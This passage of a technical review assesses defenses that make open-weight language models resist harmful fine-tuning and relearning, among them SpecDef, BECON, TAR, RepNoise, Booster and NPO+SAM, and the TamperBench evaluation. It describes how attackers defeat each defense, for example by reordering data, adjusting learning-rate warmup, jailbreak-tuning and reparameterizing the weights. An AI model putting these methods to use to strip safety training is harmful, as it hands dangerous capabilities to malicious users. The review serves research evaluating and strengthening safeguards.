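But a high condition number does not guarantee a slow attack. With κ = 1,000 and a start at x = y = 1, the loss is 500.5. One step at a rate of 0.001 cuts it to about 0.5, because nearly all of the initial loss came from x. The remaining 0.5 takes thousands of steps to remove.

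Adam would handle this example easily, because each curvature belongs to a single weight. In a network, steep curvature can still make Adam diverge. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) describes a method that estimates curvature before training and uses the estimate to cap Adam's learning rate. On an image classifier, AdamW diverged at every rate of 0.1 or more, and the cap prevented every failure. The cap failed for GPT-2 models trained from scratch, because the highest stable rate fell below the initial estimate. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reports that restraining curvature in large transformers widened the range of stable learning rates.

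### Raising the condition number for harmful tasks only

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tried to make harmful tasks badly conditioned while keeping other tasks easy to learn. They assume that the attacker freezes most of the network and trains only a new linear layer on top. For a squared-error loss and a linear network with weight matrix θ, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is

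H = θᵀCθ

where C = XᵀX summarizes the attacker's input data X. Harmful and ordinary tasks have different C, so one θ can give them different condition numbers. This is impossible if the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly. Harmful and harmless text probably share many of their main directions, which could be a serious obstacle in language models.

The method adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss. If σ stands for the singular values of a Hessian, which here equal its curvatures, the penalties are

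R_well = ½ (largest σ² − average σ²), for the ordinary task

R_ill = 2 / (average σ² − smallest σ²), for the harmful task

Minimizing R_well makes the curvatures more equal, and minimizing R_ill spreads them apart. For example, R_ill falls from 0.5 to 0.04 when the curvatures change from 3 and 1 to 10 and 1. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on R_well alone lowers the condition number, and a small enough step on R_ill alone raises it. The proof does not cover steps that combine both penalties with the training loss.

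On a linear model of house prices, the method made the harmful task's condition number 19 times larger and the ordinary task's about 19 times smaller. With R_ill alone, the harmful task's condition number rose 90-fold, but the ordinary task's rose 72-fold too. The researchers also tested two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with two other image datasets standing in for harmful tasks:

| Network | "Harmful" task | Harmful condition number, relative to the original | ImageNet condition number, relative to the original | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
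|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Car models | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | Countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT | Car models | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT | Countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% | 83.2% |

This theory doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the whole network and can therefore change θ itself. Zheng and colleagues did not test language models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama-2-7B, but it gave no protection when they fine-tuned the model on data that was 20% harmful. The harmful score was 38.6% on film reviews, 38.0% on news topics and 27.8% on math, two to four points higher than with ordinary safety training.

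### Step counts and the largest curvature

Rosati and colleagues base their theory on L, an upper limit on the curvature of the loss anywhere. Gradient descent is safe at a learning rate of 1/L and can diverge above 2/L. If D is the distance to a solution and ε is the precision the attacker wants, the standard step counts are

any smooth loss, until the gradient is shorter than ε: L²D² / ε²

convex loss with the fastest gradient method, until the loss is within ε of its minimum: √(2LD² / ε) − 1

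Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the first count by 10,000 and the second by about 10. These formulas give enough steps to guarantee success, but a particular attack can finish much sooner, as in the example where one step removed nearly all the loss.

By this account, a defender has three ways to slow training. The first is to trap the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find, and random noise can help an attacker escape them. The second is to increase D, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. Rosati and colleagues therefore choose the third, increasing L. Naive flattening lowers L, which helps the attacker.

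Measuring curvature in a large model takes a lot of compute, so they control it through the weight matrices. Some parts of the Hessian are products with a weight matrix as one factor. Increasing that matrix's largest singular value therefore raises the Hessian's largest curvature, as long as the neighboring factors are not badly misaligned with it. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, used this link to "lock" a model against training.

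The 2026 version, SpecDef (spectral deformation), needs no training:

1. It picks a few layers, five at random in the main tests.
2. It multiplies the largest singular values of each chosen weight matrix, usually the top 25, by a large number α.
3. It inserts an extra linear layer that cancels the change, so the model's outputs stay the same.

An example with a single weight shows why this makes training unstable. Suppose a model computes wx with w = 1. SpecDef with α = 1,000 would replace this with bax, where a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. The output is the same, but now increasing b by 0.001 doubles it. For x = 1, the curvature of the squared error along b is a², or one million, so gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below about 0.000002. A larger α lowers this limit, and many language models learn nothing at rates below 0.000001, so there may be no rate that works.

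### What SpecDef does to an ordinary attack

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to a version that had unlearned hazardous biology. They fine-tuned each model until it scored above 60% on the attacker's goal or diverged, meaning that its perplexity had doubled (higher perplexity means worse text prediction). The table shows averages over three runs at a learning rate of 0.000001.

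| Multiplier α | Biology accuracy after relearning | Relearning runs that diverged | Steps of harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness afterwards | Harmful runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 61.6% | none | 293 | 0.62 | none |
| 1,000 | 42.4% | at least one | 33 | 0.67 | at least one |
| 10,000 | 20.4% | all | 13 | 0.62 | at least one |
| 1,000,000 | 21.6% | all | 10 | 0.04 | all |

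With a large enough multiplier, every attack wrecked the model, including at the four higher learning rates Rosati and colleagues tried. They count this as a success because a wrecked model is no use to the attacker. Curvature-aware optimizers did not get around the defense. Muon lasted longest, but it also diverged in every run at α = 100,000.

A moderate multiplier can make the attack faster than it would be with no defense. At α = 1,000, harmful fine-tuning took about a ninth as many steps as it did without the defense. Rosati and colleagues explain that raising the curvature also enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as it remains stable.

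Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds, and benchmark scores moved by no more than one point even at α = 1 billion. The main drawback is that it blocks training on any data, including by legitimate users, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future methods could tie the steep directions to particular kinds of data, as Zheng and colleagues did. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites a later paper on such "distribution-specific curvature control".

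### The limit on raising curvature

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef. The attacker can rewrite the protected model as a larger one that gives the same answers but has manageable curvature, then train it at normal speed. The work required grows linearly with the size of the model but only logarithmically with the multiplier α, so the defender gains little from increasing α.

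In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed about 4 times as many parameters to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and about 10 times as many to undo one of 10 million. With the larger multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group.

Any defense that relies on raising curvature without bound shares SpecDef's weakness, because under fairly standard assumptions about the network, the only way to do this is to change the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these methods can prevent accidental damage to safety but cannot protect against a determined attacker.

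*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* describes a lock that works mainly by increasing the resources needed for each training step. It changes the model's architecture so that training needs far more memory, while running the model has comparatively little added overhead. The paper reports that this lock withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

### BECON's theory

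Nguyen and colleagues introduced BECON in the same 2026 paper that re-tested Vaccine and Booster. They point out that a high condition number makes slow training possible but does not guarantee it, and they derive bounds that also include the gradient's size.

Let gap_t be the difference between the harmful loss after t steps and its lowest possible value. Let σ_max and σ_min be the largest and smallest curvatures, κ their ratio, and gᵢ the gradient at step i. For learning rates below 2/σ_max, the bounds have the form

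gap_t ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ gap₀ + A × (weighted sum of ‖gᵢ‖²)

gap_t ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ gap₀ − B × (weighted sum of ‖gᵢ‖²)

where

A = (ησ_max − 1)² / (2σ_max)

B = (η − 1/(κσ_max)) (1 − 1/κ²)

Both sums give more weight to recent steps. The second bound holds when κ is above 2 and the learning rate is not extremely small. With κ = 1,000, its first term is still 74% of the original gap after 100 steps. But large gradients can cancel that term, so the attack is certain to be slow only if the gradients are also small.

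The proof assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset and a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward in every direction at every point. Language-model losses are not convex, and attackers normally use AdamW on small batches. The bounds also depend on the gradients along the whole path, whereas BECON flattens the harmful loss only near the released weights. The bounds help explain BECON's design, but they don't guarantee that it works.

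The same assumptions connect plateaus to curvature:

gap ≤ ‖g‖² / (2σ_min)

If the harmful loss is 4 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.1, σ_min can be at most 0.00125. A high plateau must therefore have at least one nearly flat direction. The condition number must also be high, unless the largest curvature is tiny too.

### BECON's loss terms

The full objective is

minimize over w: L_align + λ₁ L_plateau + λ₂ min ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max ‖g_k‖²

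L_plateau is similar to Booster's penalty on how much the harmful loss falls after one simulated step. BECON gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most in that step.

The last two terms are a proxy for the condition number, which takes too much compute to calculate for a language model. At each training step, BECON splits a batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and computes a gradient g_k for each. It then shortens the shortest gradient and lengthens the longest. If the squared lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 8, training lowers the 1 and raises the 8. The reasoning is that a sum of the products g_k g_kᵀ approximates the Hessian, so the longest gradient gives a lower bound on the largest curvature and the shortest gives an upper bound on the smallest nonzero curvature.

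Four gradients are a very rough summary of a loss with millions of trainable weights. Nguyen and colleagues measured the condition number directly in one LoRA module of Qwen3-0.6B, where the largest curvature rose and the smallest fell during training, as they intended. They did not repeat this measurement in the larger models they attacked.

### Which terms do the work?

The curvature terms alone did little to protect Llama-2-7B when the customer's task was math problems and 20% of the data was harmful, but they helped much more on other tasks. The table gives harmful scores.

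| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training | Curvature terms only | Plateau term only | Both (BECON) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 23.94% | 20.13% | 10.40% | 3.72% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 36.29% | 12.49% | 13.07% | 11.16% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 34.57% | 13.59% | 15.93% | 13.59% |

The math row is the paper's main ablation, and in it the two parts look strongly complementary. A second comparison in the paper gives 8.92% instead of 10.40% for the plateau term alone on math, so the exact contributions are uncertain. On film reviews and news, either part alone provides nearly all of the benefit. The curvature terms alone also removed between half and four fifths of the harmful answers on every task for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-4B.

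These results don't establish that steepness helps. One of the two curvature terms shortens a harmful gradient, as the plateau term does, so "curvature terms only" includes some flattening. That could explain why the two parts overlap so much on film reviews and news. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the two curvature terms separately. A run with only the term that lengthens the longest gradient would show much more clearly whether steep curvature contributes anything.

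The combination works better than Booster in provider-run fine-tuning. On the math task, BECON's harmful score averaged 3.4% across six shares of harmful data, compared with 5.6% for Booster. At a 25% share, BECON scored 7.1% and Booster scored 13.5%. BECON also had the lower score in eight of nine model-task pairs. It still worked when the harmful examples came from a different dataset, with scores below 3% on all three tasks at a 10% share. A provider that can also filter the customer's data can do better with the full version of Antibody, which scored 1.2% on math, compared with 3.7% for BECON.

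### Longer attacks on released weights

Nguyen and colleagues then attacked Llama-2-7B with harmful examples alone, using LoRA and AdamW. The table shows the harmful score after different numbers of passes over the data.

| Passes over the data | BECON | Booster | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00% | 1.43% | 13.02% | 42.63% |
| 10 | 3.43% | 2.58% | 16.31% | 50.64% |
| 20 | 27.47% | 24.32% | 15.74% | 54.51% |
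| 50 | 50.21% | 48.78% | 43.35% | 55.08% |
| 75 | 50.50% | 49.21% | 53.51% | 55.79% |
| 100 | 52.50% | 51.93% | 55.79% | 54.94% |

The table does not support the paper's claim that BECON "continues to resist" many attacks of 75 to 100 passes while TAR and RepNoise "degrade more substantially". After 100 passes, BECON is 2.4 points below TAR and 3.3 below RepNoise, but more than half of its answers are harmful. With 699 test prompts and one random seed, those differences could be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately says that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

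Booster scores lower than BECON at every point except at five passes. The gaps are small, but they are no evidence that the curvature terms help against longer attacks.

Raising the learning rate has a similar effect. Over five passes, BECON's score rose from 1.0% at a rate of 0.00001 to 34.3% at 0.00005, 47.9% at 0.0001 and 54.8% at 0.0005, where it was slightly worse than both TAR and RepNoise. The higher rates made the attack more successful, but they should have caused training to fail if BECON had made the loss steep enough to restrict the attacker.

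At 20 passes, BECON's scores varied less across three seeds (24.6% to 27.5%) than RepNoise's (15.7% to 44.4%). RepNoise's apparent lead at that point came from one favorable run.

BECON's harmful score also stayed below 6% when Nguyen and colleagues updated every weight, but that attack used only 100 examples and at most five passes over them, or about 35 updates at the default batch size.

Unlike SpecDef, BECON leaves the model trainable on harmless data. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 84.1% to 88.5% on news topics and fell from 18.2% to 16.0% on math. Before any fine-tuning, the model lost about half a point on MMLU and four to five points on two tests of science and common sense.

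### BECON added to unlearning

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON's plateau and curvature terms to NPO and unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta. After relearning on 60 examples, unlearning effectiveness was 0.64 with BECON and 0.37 with NPO alone. In a separate test, effectiveness stayed at 0.74 with BECON after three relearning passes and was 0.49 with NPO alone.

Fan and colleagues had reported 0.45 for NPO+SAM after an attack with 60 examples on the same base model, and their plain NPO model also ended at 0.37. This suggests that BECON protects better than SAM here, although the training settings differed and the BECON paper does not compare the two directly. The BECON paper also gives no MMLU scores for the unlearned models, so some of the resistance could come from general damage to the model. The attack was also tiny, since one pass over 60 examples at four per update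 is 15 updates.

### Whether the two approaches conflict

A flatter loss has a smaller gradient, which shortens each step the attacker takes at a given learning rate, while steep curvature in any direction limits how high that rate can go. A defender would ideally make the harmful loss nearly level along the route to harmful answers and steeply curved in other directions.

Earlier defenses seem to slow an attacker only through flatness. Rosati and colleagues examined the weight matrices of several defended models, including ones trained with TAR, RepNoise and NPO+SAM, and found singular values close to those of the original model. These methods had not raised curvature through the weights, which fits the earlier evidence of local flatness. Rosati and colleagues suggest combining such methods with SpecDef to make an attack harder.

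The two approaches do conflict over the alignment loss. SpecDef raises curvature regardless of the data, so a small weight change that a flat model would tolerate can wreck a SpecDef model. That is acceptable if an attacker is changing the weights, but not if a customer is fine-tuning on harmless data and needs a working model that still refuses harmful requests.

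## How do these defenses hold up under stronger attacks?

Most results so far come from tests that each defense's developers designed. When other researchers tried a wider range of attacks on models they could train freely, nearly every defense failed, usually within a few hundred training steps. In some cases, the original attack succeeded when they repeated it with the training data in a different order. NPO+SAM held out only slightly longer than plain NPO, and neither Booster nor T-Vaccine gave useful protection against strong attacks.

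### Small changes to the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defenses were meant to resist. Small changes to the tests were enough to reverse the results:

| Change to the test | Result for RepNoise | Result for TAR |
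|---|---|---|
| Data in a new random order, five runs | Worst run about as harmful as an undefended model, at two of three learning rates | Over 60% on the biology questions at least once in each of three attacks |
| Standard training software | As vulnerable as an undefended model | More consistent recovery of knowledge |
| Slower increase in the learning rate, then a gradual decrease | Not reported | Recovery in every run |
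| Harmless training data only | Most harmful answers returned after 100 examples | Most biology knowledge returned |
| Different prompt format, no training | Not reported | Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% (first release only) |

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues changed only the order and kept the same model, data, settings and code.

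The original TAR paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw across their own runs, so the original results were genuine but incomplete. An attacker can repeat a failed attack, and if each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success.

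TAR's developers also reported an average that gave little weight to the defense's worst results. The version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defense. A model that stayed at 25% accuracy in 26 attacks and reached 65% in the other two would still average below 28%.

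### Why TAR delayed some attacks

Qi and colleagues also looked at how TAR slowed the attacks it did resist. The gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the attacker's loss jumped. The researchers suspect these gradients caused oversized updates that damaged the model. When they raised the learning rate more slowly at the start, the jump mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to zero.

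The large initial gradients suggest that TAR leaves the released weights in a steep region of the attacker's loss rather than a flat one. The first updates then seem to push the model onto the high plateau that Tamirisa and colleagues saw before the loss dropped. An attacker can avoid the plateau by taking smaller first steps. Qi and colleagues measured these gradients in only one released model, but Rosati and colleagues also found large initial gradients in other defended models.

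Fine-tuning on harmless data that lacked the biology knowledge still brought that knowledge back, which should not have happened if training had removed it. Qi and colleagues conclude that both defenses may leave the information in the model and make it harder to reach. TAR's second release fixed the weakness to a new prompt format but became too cautious about harmless biology questions.

### How long NPO+SAM resists relearning

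Rosati and colleagues compared about ten earlier defenses under the same relearning attack. They were promoting a rival method, SpecDef, but they used models that other researchers had trained and released, which reduces the risk that they implemented the competing methods badly.

The attack used 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions for training and the remaining 255 for testing. It updated all the model's weights on batches of six training questions, for up to three passes, or 510 steps. As in the SpecDef tests, it stopped early if accuracy on the test questions passed 60% or the model diverged. The table gives the average number of steps to reach 60% accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation where the runs differed.

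| Model | Accuracy before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 ± 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 ± 11 | 40 | 46 ± 25 |
| NPO+SAM | 27.5% | Not reached (45.6%) | 73 ± 11 | 43 ± 5 | 63 ± 11 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 ± 20 | 66 ± 5 | 66 ± 25 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 ± 20 |

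SAM added seven steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 and three at 0.00001. The averages are consistent with accuracy checks every ten steps, in which case a difference of three steps means that one of three runs passed 60% one check later. The gap of 17 steps at 0.00003 is larger, but NPO's runs varied so much that it could be due to chance.

The clearest sign of a benefit from SAM came at the lowest learning rate. After 510 steps, the NPO+SAM model was five points less accurate than the NPO model, a gap more than twice the standard deviation of either. A low learning rate keeps the weights closer to their starting point, where flatness should help most. But an attacker can choose a higher rate, and even the undefended model needed 93 steps at the lowest one.

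TAR lasted longer than NPO+SAM at learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.00001, which is some evidence that its much more compute-intensive training adds resistance. At 0.00003, the two lasted about equally long.

### Why the first NPO+SAM results looked better

Fan and colleagues reported much larger gains for NPO+SAM, but the two sets of results are compatible. Fan and colleagues measured how much knowledge returned after an attack of fixed size, while Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to recover a fixed amount of knowledge. When a model is relearning quickly, even a short delay creates a large gap in accuracy. If accuracy climbs by four points per step and SAM delays the climb by three steps, a test that stops during the climb will show a 12-point gap, although the attacker needs only three more steps to close it.

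The original figures also imply that SAM delays the attack only briefly. After 20 examples, unlearning effectiveness had fallen to 0.57 for plain NPO and 0.70 for NPO+SAM. NPO+SAM fell to 0.50 after 40 examples, so it probably reached 0.57 at around 33. By this estimate, the attacker needed about 13 more examples to undo NPO+SAM to the same degree, or about two more steps at the batch size that Rosati and colleagues used. The delay was longer later in the attack and when the attacker reused the same few examples, but it was still small compared with an attack of hundreds of steps.

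Fan and colleagues attacked with at most 60 examples from the forget set. Rosati and colleagues tried five learning rates and used 1,020 questions in the same multiple-choice format as the test, so their attack could teach the model the format as well as the biology.

The base model may have differed too. Fan and colleagues unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B-beta. Rosati and colleagues say all the models they compared are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in their appendix they give the base as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and list Fan and colleagues as a source of ready-made models. This makes it unclear how much of the difference comes from the base model.

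### Knowledge that the model never learned

The longest-lasting model in the comparison came from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered the pretraining data instead of trying to remove knowledge afterwards. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its accuracy was still below 48% after 510 steps, while NPO+SAM passed 60% after 43. At 0.00003, it lasted twice as long as NPO+SAM. It lasted longer even though its accuracy started higher and so had less far to rise.

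A plausible reason is that the attacker had to teach this model new material, whereas unlearning leaves much of the old material in place. But this model also has a different base, which hardly learns at learning rates below 0.00001 even without filtering. Rosati and colleagues do not give step counts for the unfiltered version, so some of the delay may occur because the base model learns slowly. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot protect an existing model.

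### How long refusals last

Rosati and colleagues ran a similar comparison for refusals, using harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. They counted the steps until a classifier flagged more than 60% of the model's answers as harmful.

| Model | Learning rate 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 96 ± 5 | 63 ± 5 | 40 |
| TAR | 103 ± 5 | 76 ± 11 | 46 ± 5 |
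| RepNoise | 216 ± 5 | 130 | 63 ± 5 |

TAR added little, consistent with its developers' own weak results on refusals. RepNoise roughly doubled the number of steps at the two lower learning rates, though its model started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the undefended Llama-3.1 model is not an exact control. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers only 10% of the time after almost 2,600 steps, so a test at that rate alone would have made it look extremely robust.

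### TamperBench

The attacks above used settings that the researchers chose in advance. *TamperBench* searches for the settings that do the most damage. Its main comparison covers 21 openly available models with up to eight billion weights, including five with defenses already applied, and nine attacks:

- Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. They include full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in French, and three versions of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a pretext or trigger to the harmful examples.
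- Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless book text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA.
- One attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt.

The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and each fine-tuning attack, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and between 16 and 1,024 steps.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1. Refusals score low, and specific, convincing answers to harmful requests score high. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices per question. From the 40 runs, they kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score.

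This limit keeps the search from counting a broken model as a successful attack. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

For each of the 21 models, the most effective attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. The strongest attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which scored highest on 14 of the models. In a smaller experiment, larger models were no safer. LoRA training on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

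### How the perturbation-based defenses ranked

TamperBench also applied seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the defenses' original papers. Three of them, TAR, Booster and T-Vaccine, perturb the model during training. The comparison did not include plain Vaccine, Antibody, BECON or NPO+SAM.

TAR ranked highest of the three, but only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79. It had no effect on the other two models. The version that TAR's developers released did somewhat better, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the score rose to 24% when a language model graded them more flexibly.

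Booster's average stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so it made almost no difference.

T-Vaccine is hard to rank because it badly damaged the Llama models. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. The defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct often copied an example from the prompt, stopped before answering or refused harmless questions. Even so, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. The original T-Vaccine experiments measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, so they would not have detected this problem.

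The defenses that failed against stronger attacks on newer models were probably implemented correctly, because they worked under conditions close to those their developers had used. In a check on Llama-2-7B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. T-Vaccine, tested on the same model with 10% harmful data, had a harmful score of 7%, lower than the 15% in its original paper.

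### Tuned defenses and a weaker attack

Default settings might still put a defense at a disadvantage, so the researchers searched for better settings for Booster and for a simplified version of TAR that simulates only one attack step. They tuned both defenses against a weak LoRA attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, which is about 20 harmful examples at the batch size of 16.

After the weak attack, the harmfulness score started at 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Booster with tuned settings cut it to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. After the strong LoRA attack, every version of both defenses had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

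These results help explain why Booster did well in the provider-run tests but failed here. A provider can limit the number of steps and the learning rate, and a customer who wants to avoid attention may include only a little harmful data. Under those conditions, a well-tuned Booster may be worth using. Its results on Qwen and Llama were uneven, so a provider would need to tune and test it on its own model.

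### From thousands of steps to hundreds

*TamperBench* cites a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who observed that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside tests found that the best defenses resist only several hundred. Claims for TAR have also shrunk, from resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the version that Qi and colleagues examined to "hundreds of steps" in the abstract that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025.

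Step counts from different tests are only roughly comparable. A step on 64 examples does more than a step on six, and questions in the format of the final test may teach a model faster than ordinary text does. The number of examples and the learning rate matter as much as the number of steps.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that safeguards built to protect released weights from fine-tuning also failed against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

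### What a fair test needs

A test should cover a wide range of learning rates and continue until the attack succeeds or the model breaks. In the relearning comparison, seven defenses kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but all seven failed within about 225 steps on average when the rate was five times higher. The BECON paper sets a good example by reporting a sweep in which its own defense eventually failed.

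Evaluations should include both full fine-tuning and LoRA, because neither is always the stronger attack. LoRA largely broke TAR, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, LoRA damaged refusals much less than full fine-tuning did. The optimizer can also matter, since AdaHessian defeated RepNoise at a learning rate where AdamW had failed.

Each attack needs several runs with different random seeds. For released weights, the worst result for the defense matters most, because an attacker can keep the most successful run. For harmless fine-tuning, the average and spread are more informative, because an ordinary customer is not looking for a failure.

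Researchers should measure general ability before and after the attack. Measuring it before shows whether the defense itself badly damaged the model, as T-Vaccine did to Llama-3, and measuring it after shows whether the attack succeeded only by ruining the model. These measurements also need to be precise. TamperBench used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about two points. The permitted loss is only 4.5 points, so some attacks near the limit could pass or fail by chance.

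The data for the defense, the attack and the evaluation should not overlap. Qi and colleagues found that 75% of the test examples for RepNoise also appeared in the data used to train and attack it. To test unlearning, they recommend changing the prompt format and fine-tuning on unrelated data, since either can reveal knowledge that a standard test misses.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defense. Qi and colleagues found a more reliable attack on TAR by studying its early gradients, and Rosati and colleagues undid SpecDef by rewriting the protected model as a larger one. Developers should therefore try to defeat their own method using everything they know about how it works.

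Neither of the two large comparisons meets all these standards. TamperBench searched many settings, but its main attacks all used AdamW, and it appears to have run each combination of settings only once. Rosati and colleagues repeated their runs and tried several optimizers, but they used only full fine-tuning in the relearning comparison and checked general ability mainly through text prediction. Thorough testing also takes many training runs. TamperBench's main comparison alone required 6,720, with 40 combinations for each of eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models.

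Developers who lack the resources for such a search can make a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues cite burglary ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify the attack budget, the kinds of training covered and the worst result within those limits. The tuned version of Booster on Qwen3-8B could be rated for LoRA attacks of up to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. That rating might be useful to a provider, but it would be almost no evidence of how safe the model would remain if its weights were released.
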